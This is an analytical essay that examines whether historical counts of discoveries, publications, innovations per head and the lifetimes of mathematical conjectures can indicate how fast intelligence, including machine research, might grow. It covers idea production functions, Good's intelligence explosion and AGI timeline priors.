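# Past mathematical and scientific discovery as evidence about the growth of intelligence

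## What a record of discoveries can say about intelligence

The record of mathematical and scientific discovery includes dated theorems and inventions, counts of published papers, and lists of problems that took decades to solve. For roughly the last century, it also includes statistics on how many people did research and what it cost. Historians and economists gathered most of this material to study science or economic growth. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it as evidence about how fast intelligence can grow.

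Some forecasters use the pace of past discovery to measure how fast knowledge grew, then treat the growth of knowledge as a proxy for the growth of intelligence, meaning the capacity to find things out. They expect machines that do research, including research on better machines, to follow the same curve. People who share this method still reach opposite conclusions. Some see knowledge growing ever faster and expect machine intelligence to do the same, while others see a research workforce that has multiplied while progress stayed only steady, and they expect little more from AI.

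Any of these steps can fail. The number of papers can grow faster than knowledge. Knowledge can grow because more people work on it, without anyone becoming more intelligent. And a pattern among human researchers may depend on something specific to humans, such as the decades it takes to raise and train a researcher.

### Results, research effort and ability

The inference from discoveries to intelligence involves three quantities. The discovery rate is the number of new discoveries, or results, per year, under a stated rule for what counts. Research effort is the input, usually the number of researchers or the money spent on them. Ability is how much one researcher could discover given the same time, tools and prior knowledge as another.

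Suppose that 100 mathematicians prove 10 notable theorems a year, and that a century later 1,000 mathematicians prove 100. The discovery rate and the research effort have both risen tenfold, but we can't infer from these figures how the two groups compare in ability. The later mathematicians may be as able as the earlier ones and face equally hard problems, or they may be twice as able and face problems twice as hard.

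Like this one, most historical series measure results, effort or both, but not researchers' ability. In the biological sense, that ability probably changed little over recorded history. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) observes that "essentially constant human brain architectures" have carried out all technological progress so far. He allows that humans may have kept evolving over the past ten thousand years, but far less than if their brains had been redesigned. Schooling, writing and instruments have changed what a person with that brain can do. But there is no century in which researchers themselves became several times more intelligent, so forecasters have no historical example of what happens when they do.

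### Three shapes of growth, and the choice of unit

Arguments about the record usually depend on whether growth is linear, exponential or hyperbolic. In linear growth, a quantity rises by the same amount in each period, so its percentage growth rate falls. In exponential growth, it rises by the same percentage in each period, so its doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Here is one invented series of each kind, all starting at 100 and reaching 200 in year 16.

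| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 150 | 141 | 133 |
| 16 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 24 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
| 28 | 275 | 336 | 800 |
| 30 | 288 | 367 | 1,600 |

The linear series gains 6.25 a year. The exponential series doubles every 16 years. The hyperbolic series takes 16 years to double the first time, then 8, then 4, then 2, and would reach infinity in year 32, so any real process must depart from that curve before then. The three series stay close together for the first 16 years, and ordinary measurement error would make them impossible to tell apart. By year 30, the hyperbolic series is more than five times as high as the linear one.

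The shape also depends on what one counts. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth is exponential when measured in transistors but linear when measured in doublings. Similarly, Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in how many moves ahead it can search. Those gains seem to correspond to linear gains in Elo rating, a scale on which a given gap between two players always means the same odds of winning.

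Even when the unit is settled, two different growth curves can fit the same stretch of data equally well. In *Additive Growth*, the economist Philippon (2022) examined total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of capital and labour do not account for, which economists often treat as a measure of technology. He set the American figure to 1 in 1947 and found that it rose by about 0.0245 every year. As a percentage of the current level, that yearly increase fell from 2.45 per cent at the start to about 1.2 per cent after forty years and 1 per cent after sixty.

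To test whether productivity grows exponentially or linearly, Philippon imagined two forecasters in 1983, one convinced of each view. Each fits a curve to the years since 1947, and the two curves fit about equally well, but the linear forecast for 1984 to 2019 is much more accurate. The exponential forecaster has to explain a slowdown that, on the linear view, never took place. Philippon concludes that telling the two models apart takes at least ten years of data that neither forecaster has seen. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also supports the linear model for American productivity, using a Bayesian method that selected this model even when it was given a low initial probability.

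This is good evidence against steady exponential growth in post-war productivity, but weaker evidence that technology generally grows linearly. Philippon finds that the yearly increments stepped up around 1930, after the spread of electricity, and that British data show earlier breaks in the late 1600s and around 1830. Over a long enough period, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks like a rising curve. In his model, output per hour worked also curves upward while productivity grows linearly, because capital accumulates along with technology, so the same economy can be cited as an example of linear or accelerating growth.

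### The idea production function

A curve of results alone leaves out what went into them. Economists bring in the inputs with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new knowledge from research effort and the knowledge already held. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take a common version from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995 and apply it to AI:

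dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, or the level a technology has reached, and dA/dt is the amount added to it per unit of time. L is research effort. The two exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by one per cent and the others are held fixed.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new knowledge with respect to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the new knowledge they add. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers adds only about 1.4 times as much, perhaps because several teams make the same discovery. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) discusses this duplication under the heading "Stepping on Toes". It also mentions that λ could exceed 1 if large numbers of researchers make one another more productive, and reports no consensus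 on the value of λ.

The exponent 1−β is the elasticity of new knowledge with respect to existing knowledge. Existing knowledge can help research by supplying methods and instruments, but it can also hinder it because the easiest discoveries have already been made. A higher β means that the hindrance is stronger relative to the help. The equation has no term for each researcher's ability, so it can represent abler researchers only as a larger L, as if each were several ordinary researchers.

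Suppose first that effort stays constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of knowledge, L^λ · A^(−β), and everything then depends on β:

- With β equal to 1, A drops out of the original equation. The same amount arrives every year, and growth is linear.
- With β equal to 0, the amount added is proportional to A, and growth is exponential.
- With β equal to −1, the amount added is proportional to the square of A, and growth is hyperbolic.

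The columns of the table above show these three cases, with effort set so that each series reaches 200 in year 16. If β is between 0 and 1, each year adds more than the year before, but the percentage growth rate still falls. If β is above 1, the yearly additions also shrink.

Cunningham and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by the elasticity 1−β. Below 1, growth fades under constant effort. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, which they call a knife-edge case because any change in the elasticity ends it. Above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress speeds up even if outside inputs don't grow. They note that the elasticity can change over time, so acceleration in one period does not guarantee it in the next. They put the elasticity well below 1 in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors.

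In most of the historical record, though, effort was growing, which can offset the rising difficulty of discovery. If λ = 1 and β = 2, so that discoveries become harder quickly, and effort grows by 4 per cent a year, knowledge can grow by a steady 2 per cent a year. Knowledge then doubles in about 35 years, which by itself would cut its growth rate to a quarter, since 2^(−2) = 1/4, but effort quadruples over the same period and cancels that reduction.

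When β is above 0 and effort grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of knowledge settles at λn/β. If effort stops growing, that rate drifts towards zero. While effort is growing steadily, though, knowledge grows exponentially, so an observer who saw only the results might well conclude that β is 0 and that constant effort could have sustained the same growth forever.

### Steady progress and falling research productivity

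Research productivity is results divided by research effort. The economic studies use the term more narrowly. Bloom and colleagues define it as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. In the worked example above, the growth rate stays at 2 per cent while effort quadruples, so research productivity falls to a quarter of its starting value, although the curve of results does not show this fall.

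The main industrial example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law. A doubling every two years corresponds to growth of about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and the paper treats that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over those years the semiconductor industry's research effort rose by a factor of 18. The amount of effort that produced 35 percentage points of growth a year in 1971 therefore produced less than 2 points by 2014. Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

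But the size of the fall depends on the unit. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, and choose to count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement rather than a fixed amount. They concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the paper, asks why that choice should be the benchmark.

The change in research productivity depends on whether output is measured as percentage growth in transistors per chip or as the number of transistors added. Forty-three years of doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three million times, and the number added each year grows in the same proportion. Research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, so a unit of research in 2014 added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip as a unit in 1971. Measured by percentage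 growth, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. The percentage measure is the right one for asking whether a fixed number of researchers could have sustained Moore's Law, and they could not have. Neither calculation shows whether a doubling in transistors is also a constant step in anything one would call intelligence.

The word "effective" in the definition also reflects a decision about how to treat ability. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired rather than the number of researchers employed. If an industry hires its best researchers first and then adds less talented ones on lower pay, the later recruits count for less in the total. This correction is sensible for their purpose, but it includes differences in ability in the measure of research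 effort and relies on wages to measure them, so the series cannot show the effect of a change in ability alone.

### How the argument entered AI forecasting

The idea that machine intelligence might accelerate came from an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good, not from historical data. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In this argument, research can improve the researcher's ability, which has been nearly fixed throughout the human record.

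The idea production function can be used to check the word "unquestionably". Suppose machines do all the research, and effective effort L rises in proportion to the level of machine technology A. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A doubles the growth rate, whereas the same rise would halve it with a fixed human workforce. If β is 2 instead, so that discoveries become harder much faster, a fourfold rise in A cuts the growth rate to a quarter, even though machines still do the research and every improvement goes straight back into it.

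So Good's premises can all be true without an intelligence explosion following. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about his sentence. They say self-improvement might not run away because of diminishing returns or bottlenecks, such as a shortage of human labour, computing power or data that better software cannot replace.

Good's question thus became one about quantities, and past discovery is an obvious place to look for them. In a 2013 report on how to do this, Yudkowsky listed historical processes that had grown linearly, exponentially or faster, and warned against choosing whichever one resembles the future a person already expects. He proposed that people with a position on the intelligence explosion first express it as a set of explicit curves relating cumulative investment to output. They should then specify which historical observations would rule out which curves, and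 state their remaining assumptions, such as how regular they expect growth to be and how one curve constrains another. He presented this as an open problem.

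## Counts of discoveries and publications over the centuries

Researchers measure the rate of discovery by counting the entries for each year or decade in a source that someone else compiled, such as a chronology of inventions, an encyclopedia or a database of scientific papers. They may then divide by the population at the time. Their counts therefore depend on what the compilers considered a discovery.

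The American psychologist Harvey Lehman published early counts of this kind. In *National Differences in Creativity* (1947), he traced eleven kinds of contribution to science and art by date and nation, and described national groups that had risen and fallen repeatedly. But he held that the output of humanity as a whole had grown exponentially, and titled another 1947 paper *The Exponential Increase of Man's Cultural Output*. Later counts disagree more sharply, since the number of scientific papers has grown roughly exponentially for three centuries, while major innovations per head of world population seem to have peaked in the nineteenth century.

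### The growth of the scientific literature

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) describes Derek de Solla Price as the pioneer in measuring the growth of science. Price held that science grows exponentially, and later reviewers give an average doubling time of about 15 years for the literature. In 1963 he also proposed that growth would eventually slow and approach a ceiling, producing an S-shaped, or logistic, curve.

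To estimate the growth rate, Bornmann and colleagues combined four databases of publications. The longest series, Dimensions, starts in 1665, while the Web of Science starts in 1900. They estimated the missing early years of the shorter series statistically, then fitted curves to the cumulative number of publications up to 2018. A single exponential curve gave growth of 4.10 per cent a year, or a doubling every 17.3 years. It fitted the full set of publications better than a single S-curve did, but a chain of exponential curves with different rates fitted far better than either.

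| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

These rates don't support hyperbolic growth. The literature doubled fastest in the nineteenth century, and the long expansion after 1952 was slower. Bornmann and colleagues connect the changes to industrialisation, economic depressions and the two world wars, but did not test these explanations.

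The figures also depend on the database and the period. Two of the three researchers had earlier found growth of only 2.96 per cent a year in the Web of Science between 1980 and 2012, a doubling time of almost 24 years. In the technical sciences, the fitted rate jumps from 3.29 per cent a year before 1793 to 22.78 per cent between 1793 and 1810. Bornmann and colleagues do not explain the jump. A change in the databases' coverage seems a more likely cause than a sevenfold increase in the growth rate of research.

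### Major innovations per head of population

A count of papers gives a minor note the same weight as a major theory. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to count only developments that historians had thought important. He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from Bunch and Hellemans's chronology, *The History of Science and Technology*, and divided the number for each year by world population. The resulting rate reached its highest ten-year average around 1845 and fell through the twentieth century.

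Huebner fitted a modified bell curve to the years from 1453 to 2003:

r = k₁ · P^k₂ · exp(−k₃ · [P^k₂ · (t − μ)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions, and t is the year. The fit gives k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. If population had stayed constant, the curve would peak in the year μ. Because population grew, the peak comes later, in 1873.

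Huebner says that there were more innovations in the twentieth century, not fewer. With his population figures of 1.625 billion for 1900 and 6.12 billion for 2000, the formula gives about 26 events a year in 1900 and 36 in 2000. The rate per billion people, though, falls from about 16 to 6.

Huebner also used the area under his bell curve to estimate a ceiling on the total number of innovations. He calculated that humanity had reached 85 per cent of it by 2004 and would reach 95 per cent in 2038. The area under any bell curve is finite, whatever data it describes, so the ceiling follows largely from his choice of curve. This makes the forecast much weaker evidence than the decline per head.

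Other compilers seem to have found a similar pattern. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* describes how Woodley compared Huebner's index with three others in 2012. One came from *Human Accomplishment* (2003), Charles Murray's survey of eminent figures in the arts and sciences from 800 BC to 1950. The correlation with Murray's figures was 0.865, where 1 would mean that the two series rise and fall exactly in step. So Huebner's curve probably doesn't result from the quirks of one book. But two compilers can agree because they share a bias, since historians read one another's work and see the recent past from the same distance.

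At the rates in the table above, the stock of publications grew about 74-fold between 1900 and 2000, and the number added each year grew at least as much. World population grew only 3.8-fold, so publications per head rose about twentyfold. In Huebner's formula, yearly events rise by only about 40% over the same century, so most of the disagreement between the two measures comes from the counts themselves rather than from dividing by population. Either important discoveries became a much smaller share of papers, or the chronology did not expand in step with the discoveries.

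### The replies to Huebner

*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), a report for *New Scientist*, includes responses from several futurists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the list of events arbitrary and said that arbitrary measures cannot give meaningful results. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas behind nanotechnology, wanted to track capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. This would remove the historian's judgement about which events matter, but someone would still have to choose the capabilities. Drexler acknowledged that some capabilities have followed exponential trends and others have not.

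John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted Huebner's findings but thought they missed progress hidden inside products. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports his example that a chronology may list the automobile once, although a Model T and a Toyota Prius contain very different technologies. Smart also argued that computers do more and more design and production work, in steps too small and abstract for people to recognise as innovations.

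Huebner replied that an innovation is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology don't notice it. But this assumes that chroniclers notice the important changes, which is what Smart disputed. Smart didn't count the hidden innovations, so his objection doesn't show how large the error is.

The physicist Theodore Modis took a position between them. He agreed that change could not keep accelerating, but he expected a long, slow decline in its pace that would mirror the rise, with as much change still to come as had already happened. He based this on a list of milestones that Kurzweil had used to argue for acceleration.

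### Milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet

According to Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but a steeper S-curve then takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil extended this law back to the Big Bang, as Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable*, and forward to a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

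Kurzweil's evidence in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) included a plot of 28 milestones that Modis (2002) had assembled from thirteen data sets in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reproduces a version of the list. It begins with the origin of the Milky Way about 10 billion years ago and of life on Earth about 4 billion years ago, and ends with the Internet.

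Modis wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added. He assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and that all the milestones are equally important. The added complexity is then inversely proportional to the gap:

ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

ΔCᵢ is the complexity added by milestone i, I is the importance shared by all milestones, and ΔTᵢ is the time until the next milestone. A milestone followed by a gap of 100 years scores ten times as high as one followed by a gap of 1,000 years. The calculation uses only the dates of the events, so "rising complexity" here means only that the dates on the list get closer together.

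Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to these scores, using each milestone's position on the list instead of the calendar year. On the exponential curve, each gap between milestones is slightly less than half as long as the one before. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth, and there would be infinitely many milestones before about 2022.

The two curves fitted the past about equally well, except at the most recent point, which the exponential curve overestimated. But the exponential curve forecast the next five milestones for 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic curve forecast the next two for 2033 and 2078. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reports that none of the five arrived, and that nothing since the Internet compares with it or with DNA or nuclear energy.

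The failed forecast is evidence against the exponential curve for the milestones, and it is better evidence than the curve's fit to past data. However, Modis was judging his own forecasts, and historians may take decades to recognise a milestone. In an update to his 2002 article, Modis suggested that the milestone due around 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Someone compiling a list of milestones later might well date the start of that cluster before 2021.

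Starting the list so early is also a problem because a single law of acceleration for all of time conflicts with *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024), which describes cosmic development as slowing down during the first few billion years after the Big Bang. Modis answers the more general complaint that galaxies and inventions do not belong on one list by saying that leaving out the first two milestones barely changes his curves. That makes the fit more robust, but it doesn't show that the remaining events are equally important.

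Forecasts of this type are older than computers. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, starting from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later applied it to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### How the sources affect the trend

Historians may need decades to see which discoveries mattered, so a chronology can undercount discoveries from the years just before its publication. Bunch and Hellemans published theirs in 2004, so a delay of thirty or forty years could explain a low count after about 1965, but not a peak in 1873. Their list also includes 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner argued that the true decline was even steeper because most of these missions repeated existing technology. These entries also suggest that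 the compilers included recent events more readily than old ones, at least in spaceflight.

People can also overrate the recent past. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2019), a think tank in Washington, argues that people in every era tend to think the pace of change in their own time is unprecedented. They notice the few things that change quickly, such as smartphones, and ignore the many that hardly change.

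Forgetting old work exaggerates growth, because it lowers the early counts. Suppose that a compiler remembers three events from the last ten years, three more from the rest of the last hundred, three more from the rest of the last thousand, and so on. The gaps between events will tend to shrink towards the compiler's own date, as though a singularity were near. A compiler working in 1800 with the same kind of memory would have seen the gaps shrink towards 1800 instead. Some of the acceleration in Modis's milestones may be real, but the dates alone don't show how much. Publication databases have a milder form of the problem. One of the four that Bornmann and colleagues used collects its records from publishers' websites, and they warn that it may over-represent works with a digital footprint.

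An editor with limited space may also list about as many events for one decade as for the next, however many discoveries people made. If an editor had listed the same number for every year of the twentieth century, population growth alone would have reduced the rate per head by 73 per cent, compared with the 62 per cent fall in Huebner's formula. This does not prove that lack of space caused the decline, and it cannot explain why the rate rose before 1873. But after 1900, the effect of limited space would look much the same as a real decline.

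The main difficulty with counting papers is that the amount of content in a paper can change. Researchers who once put several results in one paper may now divide them into the smallest pieces that a journal will accept, which would make the number of papers grow faster than the number of results. Bornmann and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Fanelli and Larivière of the early careers of more than 40,000 scientists whose first recorded papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. Scientists put their names on more papers over time, but they also had more co-authors. After adjusting for this, Fanelli and Larivière found that the number of papers per scientist had not increased overall and had mostly declined. So the literature has grown mainly because there are more scientists, although this finding does not show whether the content of an average paper changed.

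Huebner also used patents as a measure, since counting them does not depend on historians' judgement or delayed recognition. He found that the number granted each year to US residents, divided by the US population, peaked around 1915. Bailey reports that the rate had fallen by half by 1985, recovered to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999 and, according to Smart, reached 95 per cent in the newest data available in 2005. The size of the decline therefore depends heavily on the year in which the count ends. The Adam Smith Institute adds that patent law changed considerably over the period, so a patent from 1915 and one from 2005 may not represent equal amounts of invention.

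Dividing by world population also assumes that each additional person is equally likely to innovate. Huebner recognised the problem with this, since a large share of the world's people live in poor countries with fast-growing populations that have contributed little to new technology. The rate per head can therefore fall because innovators make up a smaller share of humanity. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) takes up this possibility. Huebner's patent series partly avoids the problem by using the population of one rich country.

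Huebner considered other denominators and found that they made the decline steeper. World economic output per head, for instance, grew 9.6-fold during the twentieth century, 2.55 times as much as population did. He therefore called population a conservative choice. It is conservative only among denominators that grow at least as fast as population. With no denominator, the yearly number of events given by his formula rises between 1900 and 2000.

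### One invented list with several trends

These effects are easier to see when the true number of discoveries is known. In the invented example below, the number doubles every half-century. One compiler works in 2000, when historians have recognised half the discoveries made since 1950. Another works in 2050, when they have recognised all of them.

| Period | Population, billions | Discoveries, list of 2050 | Per billion people | Discoveries, list of 2000 | Per billion people |
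|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1850–1899 | 1.25 | 40 | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| 1900–1949 | 2.0 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 1950–1999 | 5.0 | 160 | 32 | 80 | 16 |

In the list of 2050, the number of discoveries rises from 20 in the first half-century to 160 in the last. The number per head peaks between 1900 and 1949, then falls by one-fifth. But if the analysis stops at 1949, the number per head rises throughout.

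The compiler working in 2000 finds that discoveries have levelled off at 80 per half-century and that the rate per head has fallen by 60 per cent. Most of that fall will disappear by 2050, even if no one makes another discovery. Counting discoveries per researcher rather than per head removes the peak altogether. If there were 1,000 researchers in the first period and their number quadrupled in each later one, discoveries per thousand researchers would fall from 20 to 10, then 5, then 2.5.

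### Recorded activity and human ability

As with the mathematicians in the earlier example, we can't infer from these counts how able the researchers were. Huebner suggested that the decline per head might reflect a limit of the human brain instead of a limit on technology, because people receive more information than they can process. He added that artificial intelligence might be among the inventions that could raise the rate again. His data are compatible with a limit of the brain, but equally with a shrinking share of innovators in the population or a chronology that ran short of space.

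Rising counts are no better as evidence about ability. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, the sociologist Ogburn (1923) argued that biological evolution does not directly cause cultural change. People add new inventions to an existing stock, and a larger stock allows more frequent invention, so culture grows somewhat like money at compound interest. On this account, recorded inventions can increase exponentially for centuries even if inventors are only as able as their ancestors. The growth of the literature is good evidence that recorded scientific activity has expanded at roughly 3 to 6 per cent a year since the late seventeenth century, but it is not good evidence that scientists became more intelligent.

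## How long mathematical conjectures stayed open

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved or refuted. One can measure how long each conjecture stays open instead of counting discoveries per year. Mathematics suits this measurement because a conjecture and its solution usually both first appear in dated letters or papers. Mathematicians can normally agree on whether a proof is correct, whereas historians may never agree on whether an invention was important. Mathematicians also need no laboratory, so a problem rarely has to wait for someone to build a telescope or a particle accelerator.

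### The AI Impacts study

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) applies this measurement to conjectures that Wikipedia mentions. In 2014, researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, recorded when each conjecture was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. In 2020 they updated each conjecture's status, then estimated what share of the conjectures was still open at each age.

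An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely, so about half of these conjectures would still be open 117 years after someone posed them. Asya Bergal, the corresponding author, suggests the figure could inform a first estimate of how long theoretical problems in AI will take to solve, to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones.

Many conjectures on such a list are still open, so it is hard to average how long they last. An open problem posed 60 years ago has lasted at least 60 years, but we don't know how much longer it will last. Leaving out such problems would make conjectures look easier than they are. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which is common in medical studies where some patients are still alive when the study ends. It counts each open problem as unsolved up to its current age, then drops it from the calculation.

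In a hypothetical set of five problems, mathematicians solved A after 10 years, C after 40 and E after 100, while B is still open after 20 years and D after 60.

| Age | Event | Problems in the calculation just before | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Solution of A | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 | B drops out, unsolved | 4 | 80% |
| 40 | Solution of C | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 60 | D drops out, unsolved | 2 | 53% |
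| 100 | Solution of E | 1 | 53% × 0 = 0% |

We never count B as solved, but we do count it among the four problems still open after 10 years. Using only the three solved problems would lower the estimated share still open after 40 years from 53 per cent to one-third.

The curve falls to zero at the end because the problem with the longest record happens to be solved. The AI Impacts curve also falls to zero, at 750 years. The spreadsheet function used to fit the exponential curve could not accept a zero, so Bergal left this point out of the fit. The fitted curve is at about 1 per cent by then, so the omission probably matters little.

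### From a half-life to a yearly chance

An exponential survival curve has a constant hazard rate, the chance per year that someone solves a problem that is still open. To get the rate, divide the natural logarithm of 2 by the half-life:

0.693 / 117 = 0.0059, or about 0.6 per cent a year

At this rate, mathematicians would solve about 6 per cent of open problems within ten years and 26 per cent within fifty. The average wait would be 169 years, longer than the half-life because a few problems would stay open for centuries. Mathematicians would be as likely to solve a 200-year-old problem in the next year as a new one.

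Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses this result to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The forecast starts from the chance that a first year of research would produce AGI, estimated from how often other difficult projects succeed. Based on notable conjectures, this chance is about 1 in 170, the same 0.6 per cent as above. The report rates the data on conjectures as better than the data for its three other comparisons, but ranks the comparison as the least informative because resolving a conjecture may have little in common with developing AGI. Its preferred estimate of the first-year chance is lower, about 1 in 300.

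Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had earlier found a somewhat higher hazard. They used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 resolved and 84 still open. They simulated lists of conjectures using four kinds of distribution for the waiting times, and compared the simulated lists with the real one. The simplest distribution, a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year (a half-life of 69 years), fitted about as well as the other three, so the data can't establish that the hazard was constant.

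Hisano and Sornette also revisited a 2010 forecast in *New Scientist*, in which Arbesman and Courtland gave a 50 per cent chance that someone would settle "P versus NP" by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Arbesman and Courtland based their forecast on 18 solved problems, and readers criticised them for leaving out unsolved ones. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41 per cent.

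That figure also seems too high. Steve Cook stated the problem precisely in 1971, according to *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019). A constant hazard of 1 per cent a year gives a 41 per cent chance that it would be solved in the 53 years from then to 2024. But the problem was still open in 2012, and the same hazard gives only about 11 per cent for the remaining 12 years.

### Why the curve cannot show acceleration

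The AI Impacts curve arranges problems by age rather than by calendar date. If mathematicians solve two problems 40 years after they were posed, both count the same, even if one solution came in 1840 and the other in 1990. So the curve can have a constant hazard whether or not mathematicians became faster at solving problems.

In a hypothetical case where mathematicians became faster at solving problems, someone poses 1,000 problems in 1900 and another 1,000, equally difficult on average, in 1950.

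| Posed in | Period | Age during the period | Open at the start | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1900–1949 | 0–50 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| 1900 | 1950–1999 | 50–100 | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| 1950 | 1950–1999 | 0–50 | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |

The success rate for new problems doubled from 20 to 40 per cent between the two periods. Mathematicians solved only 30 per cent of the older problems in the second period, because they had already solved the easier ones. When the same problems are grouped by age, 600 of 2,000 were solved in their first fifty years and 240 of the remaining 800 in their next fifty, a rate of 30 per cent in both cases. The hazard by age therefore looks constant, as it would if mathematicians had never improved.

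Detecting the change requires comparing the number of problems solved in each period with the number open at the time. In the example, the share solved was 20 per cent in the first half-century and 36 per cent in the second.

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, collected 61 conjectures proved since 1960. They averaged how long the conjectures proved in each year had stayed open, which gave 32 yearly averages. Using rank correlations and two trend tests, they found no significant change over time. They took this as evidence that people have acquired knowledge at a steady pace.

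But the age of a conjecture at its proof is a poor measure of how fast mathematicians work. Suppose 100 open problems are 20 years old and another 100 are 80 years old. If mathematicians solve one from each group this year, the average age at solution is 50. If they work twice as fast and solve two from each group, the average is still 50. The average would fall only later, once the remaining problems were younger on average. Kang and colleagues also left out conjectures that are still open, so their data can't show how likely an open problem was to be solved in a given year.

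The growth rates in Hisano and Sornette give some indication of change over time, though they are not a breakdown by period. From 1850 to 2000, the number of conjectures on their list grew by about 2 per cent a year, while the number of solutions grew by about 3.5 per cent. If each open conjecture had the same chance of being solved every year, the two would eventually grow at the same rate. Since the number of open problems grew more slowly than the number of solutions, the yearly chance of solving any one of them seems to have risen by at least 1.5 per cent a year, enough to double in less than half a century.

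This is weak evidence of acceleration. It depends on only 60 solutions, and Wikipedia's list of conjectures may omit many that mathematicians solved in the nineteenth century and now know simply as theorems, which would exaggerate the growth. Hisano and Sornette concluded that the data were too few, and the process had changed too much over time, to say anything firm about mathematicians' productivity, and they didn't claim to have found an acceleration.

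### More mathematicians and harder problems

Even if an open conjecture's chance of being resolved stayed constant from year to year, mathematicians' productivity might still have changed, because growth in the number of mathematicians can hide rising difficulty, as growth in the number of researchers did with Moore's Law.

Suppose that 100 mathematicians work on 100 open problems, and that a solution takes an average of 100 person-years. They solve one problem a year, so the hazard (the share of open problems solved each year) is 1 per cent. A century later, 800 mathematicians work on 200 open problems, but a solution now takes an average of 400 person-years. They solve two problems a year, so the hazard is still 1 per cent. It would have been 4 per cent if the problems had not become harder.

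These studies have no good long series for the number of mathematicians. Hisano and Sornette used world population instead, which grew by about 1.8 per cent a year in their fit from 1750 onwards, and they say this probably underestimates the number of mathematicians. Bornmann and colleagues found that the scientific literature as a whole grew by about 4.1 per cent a year, but this counts papers rather than people, and mathematics may differ from other sciences. Over 117 years, the first rate gives an eightfold increase and the second about a 110-fold increase. The rise in difficulty needed to keep the hazard constant is therefore very uncertain.

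The number of conjectures grew at almost the same rate as world population. If the number of mathematicians grew no faster than population, each problem had about as many people available to work on it as before. We would then expect an open conjecture's chance of being solved each year to stay steady, even without any change in difficulty or productivity.

### Which conjectures enter the lists

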